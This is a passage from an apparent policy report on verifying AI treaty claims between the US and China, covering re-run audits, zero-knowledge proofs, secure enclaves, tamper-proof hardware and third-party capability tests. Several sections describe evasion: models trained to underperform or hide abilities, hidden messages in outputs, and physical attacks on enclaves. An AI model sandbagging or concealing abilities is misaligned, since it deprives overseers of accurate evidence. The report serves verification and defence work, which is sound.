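Of the conditions that have to match, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the prover would have to record just one extra number at each step. The sealed cluster doesn't need the same chips as the prover. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips, and validated it on a complete pass through a model with four billion weights. If the prover makes a false statement about its hardware or software, the rounding errors usually won't match, so they can serve as evidence. But the program is slow, and the model used in the test is tiny by frontier standards.

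Hardware faults also cause mismatches. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips was interrupted 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 interruptions a day.

Cankaya's overview separates three outcomes. If the prover can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check. If the data match but the re-run gives a different answer, the cause could be a false record, a fault or a different model, so the two sides investigate. If the sets of computers in the sealed cluster give different results, no result leaves the cluster and the two sides investigate it.

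Trial runs would show how often innocent mismatches occur. If faults spoiled one record in 100,000, about 3 per cent of audits with 3,000 checks would contain at least one mismatch, but only one audit in 2,300 would contain two or more. Two mismatches would be good grounds for suspicion, unless one broken chip had caused both.

One reader of the overview objected that a cheat could stay within the normal rate of false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore the alarms. This is a serious problem for another part of the plan, in which AI inspectors would judge whether people were using a model for forbidden purposes, because those judgements will often be wrong. Checking which model ran is more exact, but the two governments would still have to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, and Cankaya does not specify a procedure.

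### Proving an answer instead of re-running it

A verifier could use zero-knowledge proofs to check which model ran without any of its machines handling the prover's data. The prover commits to the model's weights. For each answer the verifier picks, the prover then proves that a model with those weights produces that answer to the question asked. The proof hides the weights, but most proof systems reveal the model's structure, such as its number of layers.

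A model mostly multiplies tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum without adding up all its terms. For example, if *g*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + 3*xy*, where *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1, the four values are 1, 1, 3 and 6, so the total is 11. A dishonest prover might claim it is 12.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over *y*, written as a formula in *x*. The true formula is 2 + 7*x*, which gives 2 for *x* = 0 and 9 for *x* = 1, or 11 in total. To support the false total, the prover sends 2 + 8*x*, which gives 2 and 10.

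2. The verifier picks a random *x*, say 5. The false formula gives 42, so the prover now has to show that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 42. The true sum is 37.

3. The prover sends another false formula, this time in *y*. It chooses 16 + 10*y*, which gives 16 and 26, or 42 in total.

4. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 4. The false formula gives 56, but *g*(5, 4) is 71, which exposes the lie.

A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 such rounds. In real proofs, the random numbers come from an enormous range, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing. The commitment lets the verifier check the last value without seeing the weights.

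Checking a proof takes seconds or less in most systems, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the performance figures that developers of proof systems report. These figures are only roughly comparable because the hardware and security levels differ.

| What the proof shows | Weights in the model | Reported time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
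| The committed model processed a 2,048-token text | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| The committed model wrote an answer | 270 million | 0.7–0.9 seconds per token |
| The committed model wrote an answer (vendor's figure) | 31 billion | 0.02 seconds per token |
| One fine-tuning step followed the declared procedure | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds |
| A finished model reaches a claimed training objective on an auditor's text | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |
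| A training step applied the declared privacy protections | Up to 11 million | 0.3–8.5 seconds per example |

The 0.02-second figure is far lower than the others and comes from a company blog. In the survey's own tests, an older system, zkLLM, was slower than its developers had reported. Proving one layer of a model with seven billion weights took 48 seconds, 249 times as long as running it. All 32 layers would take about 25 minutes.

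The proof about a training objective could help with the perplexity limits OpenAI proposed, because a state might be able to prove its model's loss without revealing the model.

No one could prove every answer at these speeds, but random checks need only a few thousand proofs. At 803 seconds each, one chip produces about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips, or 0.05 per cent of a fleet of 200,000, could produce enough proofs in a day to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a share of false answers above 0.028 per cent. A model 100 times larger might need ten times as many chips, if proving time keeps growing as slowly with model size as it has for small models.

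Another problem is that proofs work with whole numbers, so their results differ slightly from a normal AI chip's unless the proof reproduces every rounding step. Nobody has yet worked out how to do that efficiently.

These proofs also have security problems. Xia and colleagues found that their modified version of the zkLLM code still accepted a proof after someone changed the weights, because the code didn't tie the weights to the claim. The fault is in the code rather than the mathematics, but it would defeat a check on which model ran. A prover can also choose weights that make a large model behave like a much smaller one, and the proof will still be valid. And since a proof covers only the work the prover declares, the verifier would still need taps to look for undeclared work.

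### The pilots

Two projects are testing parts of this approach on real hardware. Amodo Design is building one of them, a pilot that re-runs recorded work, with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It uses DiFR, a statistical method that checks whether a model produced an answer as claimed, even when the re-run isn't identical. DiFR can also detect whether the prover compressed the model more than it declared.

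Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed on racks of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo's summer 2026 description of the two projects includes no results for either.

Few researchers work on AI treaty verification. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people largely agreed on a first version of a verification system, in which the prover declares its work and the verifier checks it with added devices and a sealed cluster. The participants found essentially no community in mainland China working on the problem. It may be hard to persuade Beijing to accept a system that only American and European researchers designed, even if it doesn't require trust in American chips.

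### Checking use, or training as well

Most chips that run AI models can also train them. MIRI points out that if states banned large training runs, they would need a way to check a rival's claim that its chips were only running finished models. Researchers disagree about whether checking how chips are used would be enough.

Cankaya would start by checking how models are used, and would audit finished models until checks on training are ready. A model's answer depends on fixed weights and a fairly short text, so the sealed cluster can recompute each answer separately. Training is harder to check because each step depends on the results of all the steps before it. Chips also exchange data constantly during training, so the taps would have to enclose the whole cluster or sit on the busy cables inside it.

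The reader who raised the problem of false alarms came to accept that exact re-running works for checking a model in use, but not for checking its training. That reader also expected audits of finished models to give the most ambiguous evidence. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking outsourced training, is likewise based on the view that exact repetition is difficult when training is optimised for speed. It compares the changes that training makes to the weights and allows for differences that arise without cheating. A cheat might exploit that allowance, as with checks on a model's answers.

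Another option is to save intermediate results during training and check some of them later. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Xia et al., 2026) describes a system in which the company training the model gives its client hashes of the data passing between blocks of layers. The client then chooses which parts to check. Xia and colleagues report that this slows training by 11 to 36 per cent and, for a model with 14 billion weights, requires 179 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples.

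Checks on how models are used might hinder training even if nobody checks training directly. Reinforcement learning is hard to block this way because producing practice answers looks much like ordinary use, and a state could smuggle those answers out to train a model elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post for specialists, lists several measures and argues that any one of them would probably make training infeasible with today's methods.

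One measure is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, before a newly trained version can reach the machines that would run it. Cankaya estimates that wiping a group of servers would take tens of minutes for their working memory and hours for their drives. Another measure is to re-run answers precisely enough to keep hidden messages below 0.01 per cent of the channel's capacity. The tolerant check that leaves 0.1 bits per token allows hidden messages to use up to about 0.5 per cent. If both figures use the same scale, that is 50 times the limit, so this measure would probably require exact matching.

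The post's author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around such limits, unless AI greatly speeds up their research. The author knew of no prototype that met any of the thresholds.

The checks two rivals need depend on the claim. Checking use at the sites where the prover says it runs the model is enough to support "the model you tested is the one we run". The claim "we have no stronger model" also covers training, including at sites without taps. If monitoring makes work slow or expensive, a state has more reason to move its most important projects to those sites.

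## Testing a secret model inside a secure enclave

Re-running recorded work can show that a state uses the model it submitted for testing. The two sides still need a way to run the test without exposing the weights to the verifier or the questions to the prover. The usual proposal is an information barrier called a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a chip whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. In 2026 Google used enclaves to let outside organisations test one of its private models with private questions. Rival states would find the method harder to rely on because the chip's maker is usually based in one of their countries.

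### How an enclave works

The manufacturer burns a different set of secret numbers into each chip, and the rest of the system depends on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to issue certificates, a valid signature no longer proves that the chip is genuine.

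A second, temporary key keeps the enclave's contents secret. The chip creates this key when the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in working memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that the processor can work only on unencrypted data, so it encrypts the results again before returning them to memory. For the same reason, the first program to run in an enclave can't be secret, though it can fetch encrypted code and data later.

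Large AI models run on graphics chips (GPUs), so the protected area has to include the GPUs too. The main processor and the GPU encrypt everything they send each other. Early versions protected only one GPU at a time. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also encrypt the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

An outsider also needs to know which software is running. As the enclave starts, each layer of software, from the firmware up to the program that runs the test, calculates a hash of the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs the list of hashes to produce an attestation. The attestation includes a random number just supplied by the outsider, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as new. It also includes a new public key generated inside the enclave. Only the enclave can decrypt data encrypted with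 that key, so another machine cannot read the data by forwarding a genuine attestation.

A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. If the program left remote login switched on, an administrator could sign in and change the code after the chip had signed the attestation. Both sides therefore need to read the source code and confirm that the running program came from it. Reproducible builds let them confirm this, because everyone who compiles the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical file, and therefore the same hash. If someone substitutes a different program, one honest person who compiles the source can expose it by showing that the hashes differ.

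The lowest layers are an exception because chip makers don't publish the source code for their microcode and security firmware. Users have to trust the makers for those layers.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Manufacturers designed enclaves to protect a customer from the company that rents out the computer. In a test between rivals, two customers need to keep secrets from each other. Trask and colleagues compare this to two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both millionaires inspect a program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and send in their balances. The program outputs which millionaire is richer and then deletes everything.

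Suppose that China has a secret model and the United States has 200 secret questions.

1. The two sides agree on the program that will run the model, the one that will score the answers, and what will come out.

2. One of them starts the enclave. The only special power this gives it is to switch the enclave off.

3. Each side asks for an attestation, checks the chip's signature and compares the hashes with those it expected.

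4. China encrypts the weights with the enclave's public key and sends them in. The United States does the same with the questions.

5. Once both sides have approved, the enclave runs the test. The score comes out with a signed statement that includes the hashes of the model and the questions.

6. The enclave shuts down and the temporary key disappears, leaving only unreadable data in memory.

The first step is difficult if the program that runs the model is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting the program's owner hide parts of the code, as long as those parts use only functions from an approved public list. Those functions can multiply tables of numbers, for example, but can't send anything over a network. The tester can hide parts of the scoring program in the same way.

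A dishonest tester might rig the scoring program to hide information about the weights in the score. But a whole number from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits, so leaking a one-terabyte model this way would take more than a trillion tests. A single score could still reveal a small secret, such as how many layers the model has, so the prover has to read the scoring program before approving it.

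### Attestable Audits: a working prototype

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an enclave test at the University of Cambridge and measured its cost. Their protocol has three stages. In the first, the owner can load a model into an enclave that compresses it, and the chip attests that the smaller model came from the larger one. In the second, a fresh enclave receives the model, the test program and the questions, runs the program in a sealed-off area, and publishes the score with an attestation in a public log. In the third, an enclave answers users' questions. It loads a model only if the model's hash matches the log, and it signs each answer so that a user can show it came from a model with the published score.

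They used Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU, and Llama-3.1-8B, a published model with eight billion weights. They compressed each weight to four bits so that the model would fit in memory. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three public sets: multiple-choice questions from MMLU, news articles to summarise, and user messages that might provoke toxic replies. They ran the same prompts without an enclave on four processor cores, on eight cores (which cost the same per hour as the enclave), and on a GPU.

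| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, less compressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the processor by only about 10 per cent but more than doubled the price, because the team had to rent a larger machine and leave some of it unused. Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for the processor without an enclave. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. At 1.84 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer would take nine minutes, compared with five seconds on the GPU.

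When a state claims that its model can't do something, compression is a bigger problem than cost. The model on the GPU scored 7.5 points higher on MMLU than the compressed one, and with 500 questions, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about six points. The GPU version also had room for longer texts, so compression may not explain the whole difference. Still, a state that wanted to look weak would have a reason to submit a compressed model. The attestation from the first stage would prove where the compressed model came from, but not that it was as capable as the original.

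Amazon supplied the enclave technology and also ran the machines, so the users of this prototype had to trust a single company for both.

### The tests of Gemini

An earlier trial had shown that two organisations could agree on an enclave test. In 2024 staff from Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. Neither the model nor the data was secret. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, of which moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds.

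On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced tests in which both sides had real secrets to protect (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps private. It ran on a single Nvidia H100 GPU in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor protecting the rest of the machine's memory. OpenMined's PySyft software handled the uploads and approvals.

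AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, ran the first test with questions from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second test, using its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the model's responses.

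The model's full answers left the enclave, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them. That works for a developer and a tester on good terms, but a rival could train its own model on the answers. Two rivals would have to put the grading inside the enclave as well, so that only the score came out. Trask and colleagues do not publish Gemini's scores, so their paper is evidence only that the method works.

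The pilot also departed from the ideal design in three ways. First, Gemini relies on proprietary code that would have been too hard to rewrite with public functions, so AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all of it. Second, Google publishes the source of the enclave's operating system, but nobody outside the company can reproduce the finished file exactly, because building it requires Google's private signing keys. Third, a Google service checked and signed the attestation, so AVERI had to rely on the company whose model it was testing for part of the proof that the test was fair.

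A rival government would object to all three, though none is a serious fault in a first pilot whose main purpose was to keep test questions out of Google's training data.

### Speed and size

Trask and colleagues put the loss of speed below 5 per cent. They took that figure from Nvidia and didn't measure it themselves, but other measurements are similar. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a loss of less than 7 per cent for a Llama model with eight billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. The GPU calculates at full speed, and the delay comes from encrypting its traffic with the main processor. A larger model spends more time calculating for each message it exchanges, so the delay is a smaller share of the total time.

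Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried a much larger model, GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the model ran in enclaves across eight H200 GPUs, with a slowdown of 6.7 per cent in ordinary use. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service Pour Demain used.

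*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that current enclaves are typically impractical for models whose weights take up several terabytes. Spreading a model over many machines also creates new ways for secrets to leak. The GPUs encrypt the messages they send each other, but the timing of those messages could still reveal something about the model's design.

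### When the chip maker is on one side

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this approach assumes the chip maker and the operator of the machine won't work together against the enclave's users. That is a reasonable bet for an American nonprofit using an Intel processor in Google's cloud, since both companies would lose customers if they were caught doing so. But a government can order a company to cooperate and to keep quiet about it.

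If China is the prover and the United States is the verifier, there are four combinations.

| Chip maker | Location of the machine | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| American | United States | The American side controls both and could copy the weights |
| American | China | The chip could have a hidden American flaw; China could tamper with the machine |
| Chinese | United States | The maker could certify a false result; the United States could tamper with the machine to get the weights |
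| Chinese | China | The Chinese side controls both and could read the questions or forge the score |

Neither government could accept an arrangement in which the other controlled both the chip and the machine. The second combination is the least bad for the prover. China could put the machine in a sealed room with no outside connection, so that a hidden flaw could not send out the weights. The United States would then depend on the chip to withstand tampering by Chinese engineers.

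The closed firmware that the enclave depends on deserves more suspicion than Trask and colleagues give it. They point out that every user of the chip has the same firmware, so an operator can't use it to target one victim. But a government that had put a flaw in every chip could wait until a rival's model was loaded onto one and then exploit it.

### What physical access does to an enclave

In 2025, academic teams defeated leading enclaves from Intel and AMD using physical access to the machines. SecurityWeek reports that one of the attacks, TEE.fail, worked against the companies' latest enclaves and also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on those enclaves. An operator able to carry out such an attack might extract an enclave's secrets or misreport what it was running.

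The manufacturers didn't dispute the results. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because the product isn't meant to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states the same position. This is partly a commercial choice. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, makers have been trading resistance to physical attack for speed.

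The attacks matter for both demonstrations. Schnabl and colleagues count memory encryption as protection against a physical attacker, and Trask and colleagues write that an operator who physically inspected the memory couldn't recover the data. The Gemini tests used Intel's TDX enclave, which TEE.fail can attack. Nobody has suggested that Google tampered with its own machine, but the claim that an operator couldn't recover the data is too strong.

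For most customers the danger is modest. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that the attackers had to install equipment on the machine itself, so a tightly guarded data centre is safer. But the guards don't protect a verifier if they work for the state being checked. The summary of the AViD workshop concludes that attestation from trusted hardware is probably not enough by itself when a hostile state runs the data centre, and suggests adding measurements from outside the machine.

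An enclave's software can fail too. Meta uses AMD and Nvidia enclaves to process WhatsApp messages that even Meta shouldn't be able to read. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems with that system, including eight that might have let an attacker get around its privacy protections. Meta had invited the auditors in, but a state that found such a flaw in a test enclave would have good reason to keep it secret.

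### Hardware built for rivals

Governments could commission hardware designed to resist a hostile state instead of adapting commercial enclaves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called FlexHEG, which surrounds an AI chip and all its memory with a tamper-proof enclosure. Inside it, a small "guarantee processor" sits between the chip and the outside world and can inspect all data passing in either direction. The processor encrypts data, signs statements about the chip's work, and can run an evaluation without revealing the weights or the questions.

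If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that wipes the secrets, including the signing key, and could also destroy the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls for the mechanism to act before the attacker can extract a key or bypass the rules. No state would buy chips that its rival could switch off from abroad, so Petrie and colleagues keep the mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, with no way to trigger it remotely.

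Both governments could read the design, and experts would take apart a random sample of the finished parts to check that they matched it. If 5 per cent of the parts had been altered, opening 60 would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, provided that the experts could recognise an alteration. That could be difficult, because a flaw in the silicon can be almost invisible. Sampling also can't reveal a flaw in the design itself, since every part would match the design.

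Firmware updates are another way to tamper with the guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it might need new firmware every three months or so, and whoever can sign that firmware can change what the chip does. Between rivals, both governments would have to sign each update.

FlexHEG is a proposal, and Petrie and colleagues think its physical protection and verification software could take several years to develop. Early versions would also need occasional inspections. Scher and Thiergart consider seals and cameras feasible sooner, within one to five years, but these can only reveal tampering. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* discusses a more drastic option, a chip with one model's weights built permanently into the metal. The chip couldn't run anything else, but each model would need its own production line, and developers replace their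 models too often for that to be practical.

A test needs far fewer chips than a treaty covering every data centre. Petrie and colleagues note that even a few prototypes would be enough for an evaluation both countries could trust. This seems the most promising near-term use of the idea, because engineers could build a few dozen chips slowly while both sides watched.

### Guarded sites and parallel chips

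The two governments could also protect ordinary machines with guards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes clusters that both sides secure directly. The prover surrounds the room with metal to block radio waves and searches everyone on the way out, so that the weights don't leave. The verifier watches who goes in and what they touch to stop anyone from altering the computers.

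If the site were in a neutral country, neither side's police would control access to it. But the prover would have to transport its weights there and trust the host government not to help the other side or steal the model. A shared, guarded building in the prover's own country would avoid the transport but give the prover more chances to interfere.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from different makers, so that each side can rely on the attestation it trusts. This makes a false score harder to produce but a leak more likely. If two enclaves each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that both are is 1 per cent, so two matching false scores would be rare. But one compromised enclave is enough to expose the weights, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent.

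A guarded room makes up for this weakness, as in Cankaya's sealed cluster, because a compromised chip can't send the weights anywhere if the prover controls every exit. The enclave is then only an extra layer of defence. The two sides could also crush the machines after the test instead of trusting the chips to erase themselves. Crushing a few servers would be affordable.

### What a valid score leaves open

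Even a perfectly secure enclave could not ensure that the model performs as well as it can. A developer could train its model to underperform, and Petrie and colleagues call designing tests that work despite this a very difficult open problem. Their hardware might be able to check for such training, but that would be hard to do without revealing the developer's training methods.

Enclaves can also make elicitation worse. Testers normally look at a model's failures, change the prompt or the tools, and try again. If each change required a new round of approval as long as the one in 2024, 200 changes would take 93 hours. The two sides could instead approve a program that lets the tester adjust prompts freely and read the answers, but the enclave would then release much more than a score.

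More access could help testers detect a model that is hiding an ability. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes enclaves in which testers can study a model's internal signals without seeing the weights. They would look for suppressed abilities, or for dangerous knowledge that a developer has failed to remove. Pour Demain tried such tools on GLM-5.1, and the enclave's slowdown rose from 6.7 to 33.4 per cent. The GPU normally records the instructions for producing a token and replays them with a single command. The tools turn this off, so hundreds of separate instructions have to cross the encrypted link for every token.

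A slower test is tolerable, but the extra information it reveals is harder for a prover to accept. If a tester records 6,000 internal values per token, at two bytes each, a million tokens would produce 12 gigabytes of data about how the model works. The proposal includes a controlled exit that limits what testers can take away, so the two sides would have to negotiate how much a rival may learn in order to be convinced.

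The attestation also covers only the model that someone loaded, which may not be the state's best. As a partial answer, Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors could sign receipts for all the work their chips do, which would make compute accounting less dependent on the operator's own records. If the receipts covered a data centre's full capacity and the tested model's training was the largest run among them, those chips could not have trained a larger model in secret. The receipts would not cover chips without the new hardware, and neither country currently owns any chips that have it.

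## Third-party testing

An enclave can keep a test secret, but people still have to write the questions, draw out the model's abilities and decide what the score means. These testers could come from the rival government, a neutral country or an international office. How much they can conclude depends on how much the state making the claim lets them see.

### Four kinds of access

A tester with only the public interface types questions and reads answers, as any customer does. If the model completes a task, the tester knows it can. A failure is weak evidence, because a safety filter may have blocked the attempt and the developer could swap the model between questions. A rival may not get even this access. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 guide to the agencies on both sides, reports that the US Commerce Department used export-control law to bar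 foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

The developer can instead offer an interface without safeguards, either by switching off the filters or by supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, consider such versions necessary for estimating the worst a model could do. If a helpful-only model fails a test, refusal is probably not the cause, but weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance could be.

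Access to internal records and staff provides evidence that no interface can. It is the only one of the four kinds of access that bears directly on the claim "we have no stronger model", because training logs and chip records may show that the developer has other models. A tester can also compare the official score with the developer's own earlier tests and ask the engineers about any differences. But a prover can forge records and coach staff.

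A tester with the weights can train the model further on the forbidden task and examine its internal signals for hidden abilities. These tests give the best evidence that a model cannot do a task, but only for the model the tester received. Rival states would have to run them inside protected hardware.

### The assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that combine access, time and the auditors' independence. They write about audits of companies. The lead author works at AVERI, the nonprofit that ran the first double-blind test of Gemini, so AVERI would benefit if audits became common.

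| Level | What auditors get | What they can detect | What they can't rule out | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months; an interface with filters off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to the model's workings; records; staff interviews | Carelessness; hand-picked test results | Secret training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
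| AAL-3 | Years; all weights, training data and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment or chips | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Permanent access; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

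At AAL-1, the auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them about anything outside the model they test. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and use a statistical signature of the model's behaviour to check that customers are getting the version the auditors examined. At this level, the auditors still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them.

Two rivals could not make that assumption. Brundage and colleagues write that a very sceptical party would not rely on even an AAL-3 result when the stakes were very high. They describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade" and suggest that it may be needed to verify cooperation between the United States and China. In January 2026 they judged it infeasible, but thought it might be ready in late 2027 if large investments began soon. AAL-4 depends on unfinished technology, such as hardware attestation that still works when the hardware's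 owner is determined to defeat it.

Even an AAL-4 audit covers only one company. A state's claim about its best model covers every developer on its territory and its military laboratories, so auditors would need access to all of them, or other evidence that the rest had too few chips to train a better model. Brundage and colleagues describe a smaller version of this problem, "portfolio blindness", in which an audit correctly assesses a company's flagship model but misses a riskier model elsewhere in the company.

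### American tests of Chinese models

The United States already tests Chinese models without asking the Chinese government, because many Chinese developers publish their weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, does the testing. In April 2026, it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud chips and compared it with American models (CAISI, 2026).

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
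|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

The Chinese model was close to its rivals on the first three tests but fell well behind on the other three, which DeepSeek's own report did not include. The questions in PortBench are secret, and only a few outsiders may have seen the questions in the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used.

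DeepSeek's figures showed V4 to be about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, testing it on behalf of a rival state, found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's estimate therefore placed V4 about six months further behind than DeepSeek's did. This gap could arise without cheating, because a developer naturally reports the tests on which its model does well.

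CAISI combined the tests with a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Software then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. The published margin of ±28 points covers only statistical error. If CAISI's testing failed to bring out V4's full ability, the model's true score could be well outside that margin.

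CAISI took two precautions that a suspicious Chinese reader would want. It chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to confirm that it had set the model up correctly. But it ran V4 at the developer's recommended settings with a simple agent, and it acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers'. This setup is fair for ranking models tested under the same conditions, though establishing that V4 couldn't do something would take more effort.

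A test in one language can also miss how a model behaves in another. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

### Kimi K3, before the weights were out

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, without the weights. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The testers published their results on 23 July. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few hacking tests, and they based their overall estimate on a single set of 41 tasks.

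*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on 41 tasks that involve turning known flaws in a web browser's software into working attacks, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. The most serious kind of break-in lets the attacker run any code. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the tasks, and the top American models did so on an average of 20.

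The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and the best American models 28.5, but Kimi K3 completed all 32 in one of its ten attempts. If China had claimed that the model could not take over a small network by itself, that one run would have refuted the claim, at least for a weakly defended network, even though the average would have seemed to support it. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

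### How Beijing sees the tester

CAISI's superiors use its results for political purposes. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek compared three Chinese models with four American ones on 19 tests, and the American models did better on nearly all of them, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The announcement from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick describing a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluding that "American AI dominates". Such statements give Beijing an easy reason to reject the scores, even if they are accurate.

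In its public reply over Kimi K3, China discussed how Moonshot had built the model but did not address the model's hacking scores. Senior American officials had accused the company of distilling American models. The Chinese Commerce Ministry denied this and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to a translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry called the threat of sanctions a form of "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).

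Open weights have not reassured American lawmakers either. In a report published on 20 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warned that Chinese models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If lawmakers distrust a model that their own government can inspect, a test score from a sealed room in China would probably not satisfy them.

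### Testers whom the developer lets in

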